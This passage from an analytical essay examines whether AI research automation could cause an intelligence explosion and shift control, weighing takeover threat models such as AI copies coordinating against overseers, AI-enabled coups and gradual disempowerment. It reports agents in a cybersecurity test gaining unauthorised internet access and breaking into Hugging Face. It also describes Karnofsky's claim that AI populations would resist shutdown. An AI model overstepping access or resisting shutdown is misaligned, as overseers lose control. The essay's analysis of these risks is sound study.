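rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

After the crossover, optimization power grows roughly in proportion to the system's intelligence. In the earlier growth equation, p is then 1 if recalcitrance stays constant, 0 if it rises in proportion to intelligence, and 2 if it halves whenever intelligence doubles. Growth is faster than exponential only in the last case. Whether progress speeds up after the crossover therefore depends on how recalcitrance changes.

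Bostrom made a case for falling recalcitrance, where recalcitrance is how hard a system is to improve. He asked readers to suppose that the capacity of AI systems doubles every 18 months while the effort put into them stays about the same, which roughly matches the history of computer chips and software. If the same effort produces ever-larger gains, improvement must be getting easier.

Thorstad replies that the research effort needed to keep chips improving at their usual pace grew eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. A chip's capacity is also different from intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance.

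The history of chips undermines Bostrom's argument for falling recalcitrance, but the evidence from games is weaker because it depends on the scale used to measure skill. In chess, a lead of 400 rating points means odds of about ten to one, and another 400 points multiplies the odds by ten again. If a player's rating rises at a steady rate, the odds of beating a fixed opponent therefore rise exponentially.

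Bostrom also expected some easy gains once a machine reached human level, such as letting it read everything on the internet. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asked why a machine that could read so fast would not have done most of this reading before reaching human level. Developers did train language models on huge amounts of internet text long before the models could do research, so reaching human level would no longer bring this gain.

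### What changes at research parity

Even if AI designs stopped getting smarter, more and faster AI workers could still matter a great deal. Chalmers imagines a being that does in one second what took hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project five years.

An AI company today gets more research labour mainly by hiring people, who need decades of upbringing and education. At research parity, when AI does the job as well as people at the same cost, research labour also grows with the supply of chips and the efficiency of the software. A company can add another researcher at once by loading a trained model onto another machine. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, a blog post about AI that modestly exceeds people, adds that a human team often has to wait for the one member who knows some part of the project, while a team of AIs could copy that member.

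Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's present chips could run the AI equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (February 2026) gives a lower forecast, in which the effective workforces of the leading laboratories grow within a year or two from thousands to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands.

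A worked example with round numbers shows how estimates can differ so much. Suppose a company spends $5 billion a year on inference compute for its automated researchers, at $5 per million tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes). Suppose too that the AI's work is as good as a person's, and that a human researcher works 2,000 hours and costs $1 million a year. The result depends on how many tokens the AI needs to match one hour of human work.

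| Tokens per hour of human work | Cost of a researcher-year | Researcher-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $1,000 | 5 million |
| 10 million | $100,000 | 50,000 |
| 100 million | $1 million | 5,000 |

The bottom row shows exact research parity, because the AI costs the same as a person. The company gets 5,000 researcher-equivalents, as many as it could hire with that money if enough good people existed. Parity alone doesn't bring millions of researchers. Chan and colleagues make the stronger assumption that AI reaches expert level while costing about as much to run as today's systems.

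But parity does change how the workforce grows. Whenever better software halves the cost of the AI's work, the same budget buys twice as many researchers. If this happened every nine months, the pace at which training a GPT-2-level model became more efficient, the company would go from 5,000 researcher-equivalents to 5 million in seven and a half years without spending more. It would take less time if the extra researchers sped up the halvings. At the nine-month pace, the workforce would grow a hundredfold in five years. Chan and colleagues note that the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

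A hundred times as many researchers would make progress less than a hundred times as fast, because they would duplicate some of each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. One researcher who thinks ten times as fast would avoid some of these delays, so speed may help more than numbers, although faster researchers would spend more of their time waiting for experiments.

Chan and colleagues consider the reverse case, in which today's researchers are ten times fewer or slower, and conclude that AI progress would probably slow dramatically. That is plausible, and it suggests that research labour matters at its present scale. But it doesn't show that a tenfold increase in labour would help as much as a tenfold cut would hurt. A company that lost nine-tenths of its staff would give up even its most promising projects, while one that grew tenfold would add projects it had previously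 thought less worthwhile.

### Can many mediocre researchers replace one excellent one?

Counting researcher-equivalents assumes that enough weak researchers add up to a strong one. Tadepalli points out that the standard economic model of research makes the same assumption. It implies that a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead treats the share of research tasks that AI can do separately from how cheaply it does them.

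Having many researchers helps most when each attempt has some chance of success and success is easy to recognise. If a weak researcher has a 1% chance of finding a useful improvement on each attempt, 300 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. If the chance is one in a million, reaching 95% takes about 3 million attempts. If the idea is beyond all the researchers, no number of attempts will produce it. Somebody also has to pick out the good idea from the failures, which in AI research can often be done with a trial run, though trial runs use chips.

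Better researchers also waste less effort. *Intermediate Superintelligence* illustrates this with an old puzzle. Two cyclists 20 miles apart ride towards each other at 10 miles per hour, while a fly travels back and forth between them at 15 miles per hour. How far does the fly travel before they meet? One can add up an infinite series of shorter and shorter trips, or notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles.

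Differences in ability multiply in a large project. A programmer whose plan has twice as many steps, and who takes twice as long over each one, needs four times as long to finish. By the same reasoning, an AI only 10% better than people at each of ten nested layers of a project would be about 2.6 times as productive.

It would matter whether AI were slightly better or slightly worse than the best researchers, because a million copies of a first-year student might never have Radford's best idea. A million copies of a system slightly better than Radford would not have that problem, though they might still get in each other's way. According to the blog post, if a million Einsteins worked together, many would probably end up on routine work or waiting for experimental results. The post leaves open whether a superintelligent AI would be three times or a thousand times as productive as people at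 AI research.

### When AI can do almost all of the work

Suppose AI instantly does the work that once took up 90% of a research project's time, and people do the rest at their usual speed. A project that used to take ten months now takes one, so research runs ten times faster. Making the AI better at its part would not speed up research any further. Thorstad uses the same arithmetic to argue that a single bottleneck can hold back self-improvement.

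The limit on the speed-up is 1 divided by the share of the work that people still do. It is 2 if AI does half of the work, 10 if it does 90% and 100 if it does 99%. Real speed-ups would be smaller, because AI also takes time. If AI did 90% of the work ten times as fast as people, the whole project would go 5.3 times as fast.

The arithmetic assumes that the remaining human work is unavoidable. In practice, a company might replace some of it with more of the work AI does well, such as by running a hundred small trials instead of having an experienced researcher choose the best three. That would raise the limit if the company had spare chips.

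More importantly, the human share need not stay at 10%. Each time AI halves it, the maximum speed-up doubles, from tenfold to 20-fold to 40-fold. The last few tasks may be the hardest to automate, and Chan and colleagues say that there is no data on which tasks will remain or how much they will slow research. A bottleneck at 90% is therefore a good reason to doubt that an explosion is imminent, but even a steady tenfold speed-up would bring many of the dangers that Ord describes.

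### Is "human level" the right threshold?

AI skills are so uneven that "human level" may be the wrong thing to watch for. Language models already process text far faster than any person and cover far more subjects, yet they can fail at tasks an experienced researcher finds easy. Since skills improve at different rates, the first AI to have every skill that research requires will probably be far better than people at some of them, even if it is only slightly better than human researchers on average.

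An AI slightly better than human researchers might not do research the way people do. The first chess programs to beat world champions probably had worse judgement about positions, but they made up for it by examining far more moves. An AI with poor taste in research ideas might similarly succeed by testing far more of them. It could also remain worse than people at recognising faces or telling jokes without its research being any slower.

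Chalmers argued that a chain of AI systems, each designing a better one, could in principle start with a system far below human level overall, though he was not sure that any such system could design a better one. The more important threshold may be the point at which AI, with people still helping, can bring full automation of research within reach. That point could come before AI matches human researchers.

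Uneven abilities can also delay the danger. An AI that was superhuman at writing code and running experiments, but unable to tell which results mattered, would leave that judgment to people, so the limit in the 90% example would apply. *Intermediate Superintelligence* predicts that AI will master research tasks gradually, over years if not decades. The post dates from the time of GPT-4, when AI could handle only small, self-contained programming tasks, so its timetable deserves less weight than its reasoning. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems can now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days.

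### How long do the gains have to last?

Thorstad's broadest objection is that rapid growth seldom lasts. A well-known model from 1960 extrapolated the accelerating growth of the world's population and projected that the population would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion. Thorstad argues that advocates of an intelligence explosion have to show that rapid growth will continue while intelligence increases by several orders of magnitude, and that such an extraordinary claim needs exceptionally strong evidence.

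Thorstad expects research to slow as the easier discoveries are used up, much as fishing slows in a pond that nobody restocks. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell from more than forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. AIs doing research would face the same problem, because the remaining discoveries are harder to make no matter who is looking. Even a small decline in returns would become large if it compounded over many generations.

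The best reply is that even as discoveries get harder to find, researchers can make them at a growing rate if the number of researchers rises fast enough. Better AI software would make it possible to run more AI researchers, whereas a better drug doesn't add to the number of people looking for the next one. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that AI software has probably been improving faster than the research effort behind it has been growing, as this argument requires.

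Thorstad also concedes that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that takes us only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". The threshold argument may need only that much progress, so it could survive even if the singularity hypothesis is false. But Thorstad warns that anyone who argues that less powerful machines are dangerous must also show in detail how ordinary advantages, such as skill at hacking, money or social influence, could lead to catastrophe.

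## How large a lead would be enough to shift control?

A lead in AI research would give a developer or an AI system power over other people only if it could turn that lead into something that overcomes resistance, such as weapons, money, political support or access to important computers. It would have to do this before others caught up or intervened.

The lead also has to be over the right people. A company that wants to dominate other companies and states needs to be ahead of them, whereas an AI system that escapes human control needs to be ahead only of its overseers, which is possible even if a dozen rival companies have systems just as good. Sienicki and Sienicki express the lead over overseers as what AI systems can do minus the capacity of people and institutions to monitor, constrain and interrupt them. They admit that neither quantity has an agreed scale. A growing gap doesn't prove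 that control has failed, because the safeguards may have been stronger than necessary, and a gap that stays the same may have been unsafe all along.

### Two developers six months apart

Suppose two developers progress at the same steady pace, with one six months ahead. Each triples its pace when it reaches research parity, the point at which AI researchers start to add to the work of its human researchers. In the six months after the leader reaches parity, it makes a year and a half of progress, measured at the old pace. The follower makes half a year of progress in that time and then reaches parity itself. The gap has grown from half a year of progress to a year and a half.

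From then on, both move at triple pace and the gap stays the same. In calendar time the gap never changed, since the follower still reaches each point six months after the leader. The outcome is different if the follower gets hold of the leader's AI early or has too few chips to speed up as much.

| What the follower does | Gap one year after the leader reaches parity, in years of progress at the old pace |
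|---|---|
| Gets the leader's AI after three months and triples its pace | 1 |
| Reaches parity after six months and triples its pace | 1.5 |
| Reaches parity after six months but only doubles its pace | 2 |
| Never speeds up | 2.5 |

If all this progress were in algorithmic efficiency, which had been doubling about every nine months, a gap of a year and a half would let the leader run four times as many copies of an equally good AI on the same chips. A gap of two and a half years would let it run ten times as many. The leader might instead use its progress to build more capable systems. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems in 2023 could complete only AI research tasks that take people seconds, while those of 2026 complete tasks that take experts hours to days. A year and a half is about half the time that improvement took.

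Whether a lead would be decisive depends on the contest. Four times as many programmers might give a company a slightly better product, but in computer security, a system that finds flaws its opponent can't might win nearly every time.

The calendar lead matters separately, because it sets how long the leader has to use its advantage. In the basic example the leader has six months before the follower has equally good AI. If the leader needs a year to build a new weapon, the follower will have that AI for the last six months of the work.

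### How far behind are rivals now?

Edwards and Emberson estimate in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026) that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models by about four months. Chan and colleagues cite this estimate when they suggest that the spread of technology could help preserve checks on power.

In the two-developer example, a four-month lead would become a year of progress if reaching parity tripled the leader's pace, and more than three years if it multiplied the pace by ten. So a four-month lead is not obviously too small to matter. But this assumes that the follower gets no help from the leader's discoveries until it reaches parity, and developers currently learn a great deal from one another's published work and released products.

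The four-month figure covers only models that the public can use. Companies use new systems internally before releasing them, so the figure doesn't measure the gap between their private systems. Even when two users download the same model, the one with more chips has an advantage because it can run more copies.

### Winning through overwhelming technology

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as a level of technological and other advantages that would let one project achieve "complete world domination". A project with that advantage might choose not to use it. Control can also shift with a smaller advantage, since a company could put itself beyond the reach of its own government without being able to defeat the rest of the world.

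Bostrom's route to this advantage requires abilities far beyond human ones in areas such as strategy, persuasion, hacking and inventing new technology. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), also relies on superhuman AI. Aschenbrenner predicts that automated AI research will soon produce superintelligence, which will solve robotics, transform other sciences within years and set off an "industrial explosion". He thinks superintelligence would probably give its owner a decisive military advantage.

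Chan and colleagues make the more limited claim that a state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. They add that the prospect alone might lead rivals to threaten or take pre-emptive action, so a lead could be dangerous before it became decisive.

The main objection is that weapons and factories take time to build, however clever their designer. New technology needs experiments, specialised materials and often official permission. Chan and colleagues accept that these requirements could prevent even generally superhuman AI from speeding up technology much. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) tried to measure the effect with a simple model of research.

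In Luuk's model, an agent makes discoveries by testing hypotheses one at a time. It picks the best available hypothesis with probability β, which stands for its intelligence, and otherwise picks at random. If a share r of the hypotheses are productive, its chance of picking a productive one is

β + (1 − β)r

If a superintelligent agent has a β of 0.9, an ordinary one has a β of 0.1, and r is 10%, their chances are 91% and 19%, so the superintelligent agent makes discoveries 4.8 times as fast. Its advantage grows as productive hypotheses get rarer, but it can never exceed a factor of nine, the ratio of 0.9 to 0.1.

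Luuk also simulated the effect of slow tests. When each test took one unit of time, an agent that always chose the best hypothesis finished in 9.4 units. When each test took 100 units, it took 902 units. Compulsory approvals slowed the cleverer agents most, because those agents wasted little time elsewhere. In the simulation with fast tests, approvals cut the superintelligent agent's advantage over the ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

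The ninefold limit is of little use for judging real research, because it follows from setting the ordinary agent's β at 0.1 and assuming that cleverness affects only the choice of test. A company with a million AI researchers could run many tests at once, and a better scientist might learn more from each test or find a quicker one. A ninefold speed-up would also be very large, enough to turn a six-month lead into four and a half years of progress. The point about slow tests is stronger, because some experiments take months no matter who designs them.

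Slow tests and approvals make it hard to use a lead of a few months to win through new physical technology. As Luuk says, they give much less protection when the whole contest takes place on computers.

### Could one project pull ahead gradually?

Bostrom and Yudkowsky pictured one project leaving everyone behind in a very fast intelligence explosion. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thought that a slower one could have the same result. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted for the sake of argument a prediction by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. The argument then runs:

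1. Several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. So a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have taken over the world.
2. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of between 3 years and 0.3 years is worth as much as 30 years was then.
3. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology, and a project could keep one by keeping its discoveries secret. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb.

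Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30% chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in this way. No single AI system would have to be much better than people, but the project as a whole would need technology that nobody else had.

In the two-developer example, a six-month lead becomes 30 years of progress only if the leader speeds up sixtyfold. In Kokotajlo's own illustration, the lead narrows to six months, which at 10 to 100 times the old pace equals 5 to 50 years of progress (the post gives 15 to 150). The comparison with the Industrial Revolution is loose, because a year of recent AI progress may change more than a year did then.

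In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Similarly, once both developers have reached parity, the gap in ideas between them grows while the gap in time stays the same.

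The leader does worse if most discoveries are public. Suppose each developer gains 200 ideas a year and the leader is 100 ideas ahead, a six-month lead. Public research then makes everyone ten times as fast, while the leader's secret discoveries increase its lead to 120 ideas. The follower can now gain 120 ideas in 22 days. Under these conditions, a lead can last only if one project produces a large share of all the progress itself.

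This is a more precise version of an older objection. The economist Robin Hanson argued against Yudkowsky that improvements in AI would come from many teams and spread through the economy by trade. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) gives a reason to expect them to spread this way. People usually sell their intellectual work instead of keeping their knowledge private, and the owners of AI systems have the same incentive to sell.

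At parity, the leader may stop selling its best systems if its AI is worth more as a research staff than as a product. Kokotajlo had also argued that leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which would not speed up as much as research. If a secret takes a year to leak and the leader works at triple pace, the leader will have made three years' worth of progress by the time others learn the secret. After withdrawing the original argument, Kokotajlo still thought that a company starting with 30% of the strategically relevant research would probably have enough to gain a decisive advantage. The 30% figure is a guess, but outsiders could try to estimate a company's share of that research.

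Kokotajlo was thinking of a company that used its technology to gain political control of the government it operated under. Such a company would not have to beat a government in a war.

### Does intelligence bring power?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that a more intelligent system is automatically more powerful. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, replaces "intelligence" with capability and power, and defines power as the ability to change one's environment. A system can be highly capable and have little power, because people decide what it is allowed to do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and more and more human work to consist of directing AI.

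Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to change the world slowly. A commentary on their essay by the technology publisher O'Reilly notes that "factories aren't rebuilt overnight". The two authors divide the rise of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, creating a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to use it is diffusion. Narayanan's slides in *AI as Normal Technology* stress the "big gap between models and products".

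Slow diffusion is a good objection to Aschenbrenner's industrial explosion, which has to pass through factories and supply chains, but a weaker one to anything that happens inside one organisation. An AI company can use a new model in its own research on the day it finishes training, without having to persuade customers to adopt it. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the essay, adds that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, that wouldn't mean AI will go on behaving like earlier technologies.

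Grace uses comparisons to dispute the link between intelligence and power. Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob, an average person in modern America, can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from knowledge other people accumulated and institutions that let strangers work together. Geniuses in Bob's society live much as he does. By Grace's rough figures, an American with an IQ of 130 earns only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average intelligence.

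Grace applies this to AI. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the century's most gifted mathematicians, among them. So an AI somewhat cleverer than a person should not be able to invent better weapons than a whole society can. An AI twice as clever as anyone else would get a larger share of existing technology rather than technology twice as good. It might not get even that, since it has no legal rights and its wages go to its owner.

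This is a strong objection to stories in which one slightly superhuman machine takes over the world, but a much weaker one to stories about a large population of machines. Grace thinks AI systems will probably be better than people at absorbing society's knowledge and at coordinating, the two things that gave Bob an advantage over Alice. Grace suggests that whether AI could take over depends on how much thinking AI systems do in total and how much of it they direct at gaining power. They probably couldn't take over the world if together they were slightly more capable than von Neumann, but probably could if they matched a million human civilisations.

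Even a million AI researchers would need people or robots to do physical work. Most of the Manhattan Project's workers, for example, built and ran its plants.

### Strength in numbers

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on the blog Cold Takes, makes its case without assuming superhuman intelligence. It assumes that an AI can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do, and that training this AI costs far more than running it. Using cost estimates from a report by researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky calculated that whoever trained the first such system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

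That many copies would be more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to buy more hardware, or find ways to run more copies on each chip. Karnofsky compares them to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. Such people would be worrying even without bodies on Earth.

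The size of this population is very uncertain: the earlier estimates for a single company ran from thousands of researcher-equivalents, at exact research parity, to millions or more. Karnofsky's argument is weak with thousands of copies and much stronger with hundreds of millions. It therefore depends on AI labour becoming far cheaper than human labour, though no copy has to be cleverer than a person.

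Karnofsky's argument also depends on the copies working together against people. He assumes they would and leaves the reasons for other posts. If they did, competition between AI companies would offer little protection, because different companies' AI systems would be on the same side. Otherwise, most of the copies would be working for people, and any that turned against people would face defenders as capable as themselves.

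Some evidence suggests that copies can coordinate when nobody wants them to. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents communicated over a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But METR (August 2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test calculated their scores. The agents also all belonged to one company. The incident shows that large-scale cooperation against instructions doesn't require superhuman ability, but it doesn't show that AI systems from rival companies would unite to take power.

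People could also switch off the computers. Karnofsky replies that a large population of AI systems would probably find some way to protect itself from shutdown, especially if AI systems worldwide worked together. This is the weakest step in the argument. If Grace is right that the proceeds of AI work go to human owners, a population of AI workers could produce enormous wealth without owning any of it.

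The overseers would have AI too. Grace points out that an AI agent that made pictures would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist using AI tools in late 2022. If overseers' tools improve along with the systems they watch, those systems' lead may stay small. But Chan and colleagues warn that nobody yet knows how to use AI systems reliably for oversight, and that recent generations have become harder to oversee.

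### A small group with obedient AI

People might also gain the lead. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. Chan and colleagues, who cite the paper, say the main mechanism is that automating important state functions could reduce the human support someone needs to take or keep power. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems did those jobs and obeyed only a few people, those few could act without anyone else's consent.

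These systems would have to do the relevant jobs about as well as people, without being superhuman, and be loyal to the group instead of to the law. The group needs an advantage over its own country's courts, legislatures and officials. It doesn't need a lead over foreign rivals, because equally good AI in another country does not protect citizens from their own government. Privileged or secret access to the best systems could give the group that advantage, even if its country were behind the rest of the world.

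It helps that governments automate their work gradually, and Chan and colleagues expect this danger only "in the longer run". Grace points out that people can't be sure what an AI system's values are or how it will behave in a given case. This is a problem for would-be usurpers too, since a ruler who replaced an army with AI systems would risk their being disloyal.

Open-weight models offer less protection than the four-month gap suggests. They could help journalists and opposition parties detect and document abuses, but they can't make anyone obey a court order. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring AI systems to follow the law, which would restore some of the protection that came from people's ability to refuse. This safeguard would work only if the group could not remove the requirement.

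### Handing over control gradually

People could also lose control without anyone having a lead. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people to take part in them. As AI replaces people in these roles, these institutions have less reason to serve human interests. This could happen even if every organisation had the same AI and it was not better than people at everything, as long as it was good and cheap enough for each organisation to prefer it.

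Sienicki and Sienicki describe this as a sequence in which people transfer important decisions to AI systems, become less able to influence events, and eventually have no realistic way to take the decisions back. A hospital, for example, might let an AI system allocate its beds because the system does it better. Years later, the staff who knew how to allocate beds have left, the hospital has built its other procedures around the system, and switching it off would put patients at risk. The managers could still order it switched off, but they would be very reluctant to.

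Sienicki and Sienicki stress that delegation alone doesn't amount to loss of control. People may keep the right to make the final decision, other ways of doing the work, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something like this, with people's jobs shifting towards supervising AI. But supervisors need to understand what they are approving. Chan and colleagues worry that as people do less AI research themselves, they will lose the opportunity and the expertise to notice problems.

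Grace compares AI to large companies. They pursue goals that differ from the public's, seek power and can do things far beyond any individual, yet society mostly keeps them under control. Grace notes that this may be because companies consist of people, who can restrain them. A gradual handover to AI would remove that restraint, so past success in governing companies is weak evidence that the same methods would work on institutions run by AI.

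There is also little evidence that the process would become irreversible. People depend on electricity and computers in much the same way, and still decide how to use them. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step needs its own support, and the last step has the least. AI would be different because it would take over both the work and the judgement people would use to reconsider the arrangement.

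A gradual handover doesn't require recursive self-improvement, but faster progress would make the handover harder to correct. Suppose a government agency needs a year to compare an AI system's decisions with those of its own staff. If a new generation arrives every two years, the agency can finish the comparison before it has to decide about the next one, but if one arrives every two months, the tested system will be six generations behind when the results come in.

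## How strong must the feedback be for AI progress to keep accelerating?

Better AI adds research effort, which speeds up the next improvement, but the remaining discoveries get harder to make, which slows it down. With a fixed stock of chips and no new staff, each generation of AI arrives sooner than the last only while the first effect outweighs the second.

### From research effort to the growth exponent

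In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a simple law for how research produces ideas. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI:

dA/dt = c × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, L is the amount of research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. It is probably lower because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.5 times as fast.

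The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

With β at 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about 29% unless research effort rises to compensate.

When people do the research, L depends on hiring. Now suppose that AI does all of it. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L equals K × A, where K is the stock of chips. Putting this into Jones's law gives

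dA/dt = c × K^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

With K fixed, this is the growth equation from earlier, with exponent p = 1 + λ − β. Each doubling of A takes less time than the last if p is above 1, that is, if λ is larger than β.

Economists often express the same condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research, whose threshold is also 1. If A grows at a steady percentage rate, L^λ × A^(−β) must stay constant, so A doubles λ/β times each time research effort doubles. The same is true for cumulative effort, which doubles at the same pace as current effort if both grow exponentially. The ratio is convenient because one can estimate it from the past growth rates of A and research effort, without knowing λ or β separately.

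But r shows only whether progress accelerates, while p also shows how sharply. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2 and p is 1.1. If λ is 0.12 and β is 0.1, r is still 1.2, but p is only 1.02, so each doubling takes only slightly less time than the one before.

### Ten doublings

Suppose λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of A takes six months. The table shows what happens next for three values of β.

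| β | r | p | Tenth doubling takes | Ten doublings take | Twenty doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 3.2 months | 45 months | 67 months |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 6 months | 60 months | 120 months |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 15 months | 100 months | 383 months |

In the top row, doubling A gives the company twice as many AI researchers, which multiplies A's growth rate by 1.52. Ideas also get harder to find, which multiplies the growth rate by 0.71. Together these effects raise the growth rate by 7%, so the next doubling takes 7% less time. In the bottom row, the second effect outweighs the first, so each doubling takes 11% longer than the last.

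Ten doublings multiply A by about a thousand. That takes less than four years in the top row and more than eight in the bottom one, a difference that would matter a great deal to anyone trying to regulate AI. Crossing the threshold changes the time much less. With λ still at 0.6, ten doublings take 55 months if r is 1.05 and 66 months if r is 0.95, even though the equations lead to infinity only in the first case.

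The threshold matters more when the total improvement is larger. Twenty doublings, a factor of about a million, take less than six years in the top row and almost 32 years in the bottom row. So knowing whether the feedback is above or below 1 matters most if a shift of control would require a very large improvement and software can improve that much.

Feedback can also make progress much faster when r is below 1. Suppose, in the bottom row, that the research staff never grows and gets no help from AI. If the first doubling still takes six months, ten doublings take 132 years. A feedback loop too weak to keep progress accelerating would still shorten this to a little over eight years.

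### Estimates from past research

In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, research has become harder as technology has improved. Cunningham and colleagues report that studies of software, including one by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024), also find that better algorithms alone do not keep progress accelerating. In Jones's law, this means β is above zero, so a research staff of fixed size would make slower and slower percentage gains.

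The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas concluded in November 2026 that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, presents this as evidence against an explosion. It does lower the chance of one, but it doesn't imply that r is below 1, because ideas get harder to find in all three rows of the table. Whether progress accelerates depends on how much harder they get, compared with how much research effort each improvement adds.

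Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried to make that comparison for Forethought in 2025. They started with how fast software had improved in different parts of AI:

| Task | Time for efficiency to double |
|---|---|
| Training image recognition systems, 2012–2019 | 16 months |
| Training translation systems | 4 to 6 months |
| Training systems to play Go | 4 months |
| Training language models, 2012–2023 | 8 months |
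| Running language models of equal quality, per dollar, since late 2021 | 3.6 months |

They gave most weight to language models because they are the most likely basis for automated researchers. The eight-month figure was probably too slow because it left out improvements made after a model's initial training. The 3.6-month figure was probably too fast because it included cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They settled on about six months for both training and running models, a pace that is probably faster than the growth in the number of researchers. On this estimate, r is above 1, so AI progress would accelerate with a fixed stock of chips once AI could do all the research.

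The value of r is sensitive to the growth rates used. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading AI companies have doubled or tripled each year. At those rates, r is between 1.3 and 2 if efficiency doubles every six months (fourfold growth a year), and between 0.95 and 1.5 if it doubles every eight months. Other published estimates of algorithmic progress widen the range. One study estimates that progress in initial training is 2.5-fold a year for the largest models, which gives an r of 0.8 if research effort triples each year. A 2026 estimate of tenfold a year for all software improvements gives an r of 3.3 if effort only doubles.

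Most of these combinations give ratios above 1, but they share some weaknesses. A company's staff includes people who do no research, and the number of chips used for experiments has grown even faster than the staff. If those chips drove much of the past progress, adding only AI researchers would achieve less than these ratios imply. But doubling times measure how efficiently AI does what it could already do. Eth and Davidson point out that new abilities, such as the training that turned text predictors into useful assistants, may have mattered more, and leaving them out makes r look too small.

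### How strong is the loop today?

Eth and Davidson asked what would happen after full automation, when doubling A doubles the research workforce. Cunningham and colleagues asked how strong the loop is now, while people still do much of the work. They measure each link by its elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. The strength of the whole loop is the product of three elasticities:

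1. how much algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises (this is r, or λ/β);
2. how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable;
3. how much more capable AI becomes when algorithmic efficiency rises.

Acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three factors is above 1. In the simple model, doubling A doubles research effort, so the second and third factors multiply to exactly 1 and the product equals r.

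For the first elasticity, they assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, which gives an r of 1. For the third, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for general ability that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Judging by past models, doubling the computation used for training adds about 4.5 points, and they assumed that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds as much. On their scale, this is an elasticity of 6.5.

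They had almost no direct evidence about the second elasticity, so they calculated how large it would have to be for progress to keep accelerating. If r is 1, the threshold is 1 divided by 6.5, or about 15% more research productivity for each ECI point. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, it adds 4.5 points, and a gain of about 15% per point, compounded, roughly doubles research productivity. With r at 1, that is just enough to keep algorithmic efficiency growing at a steady percentage rate. If each point added more than about 15%, the growth rate would rise.

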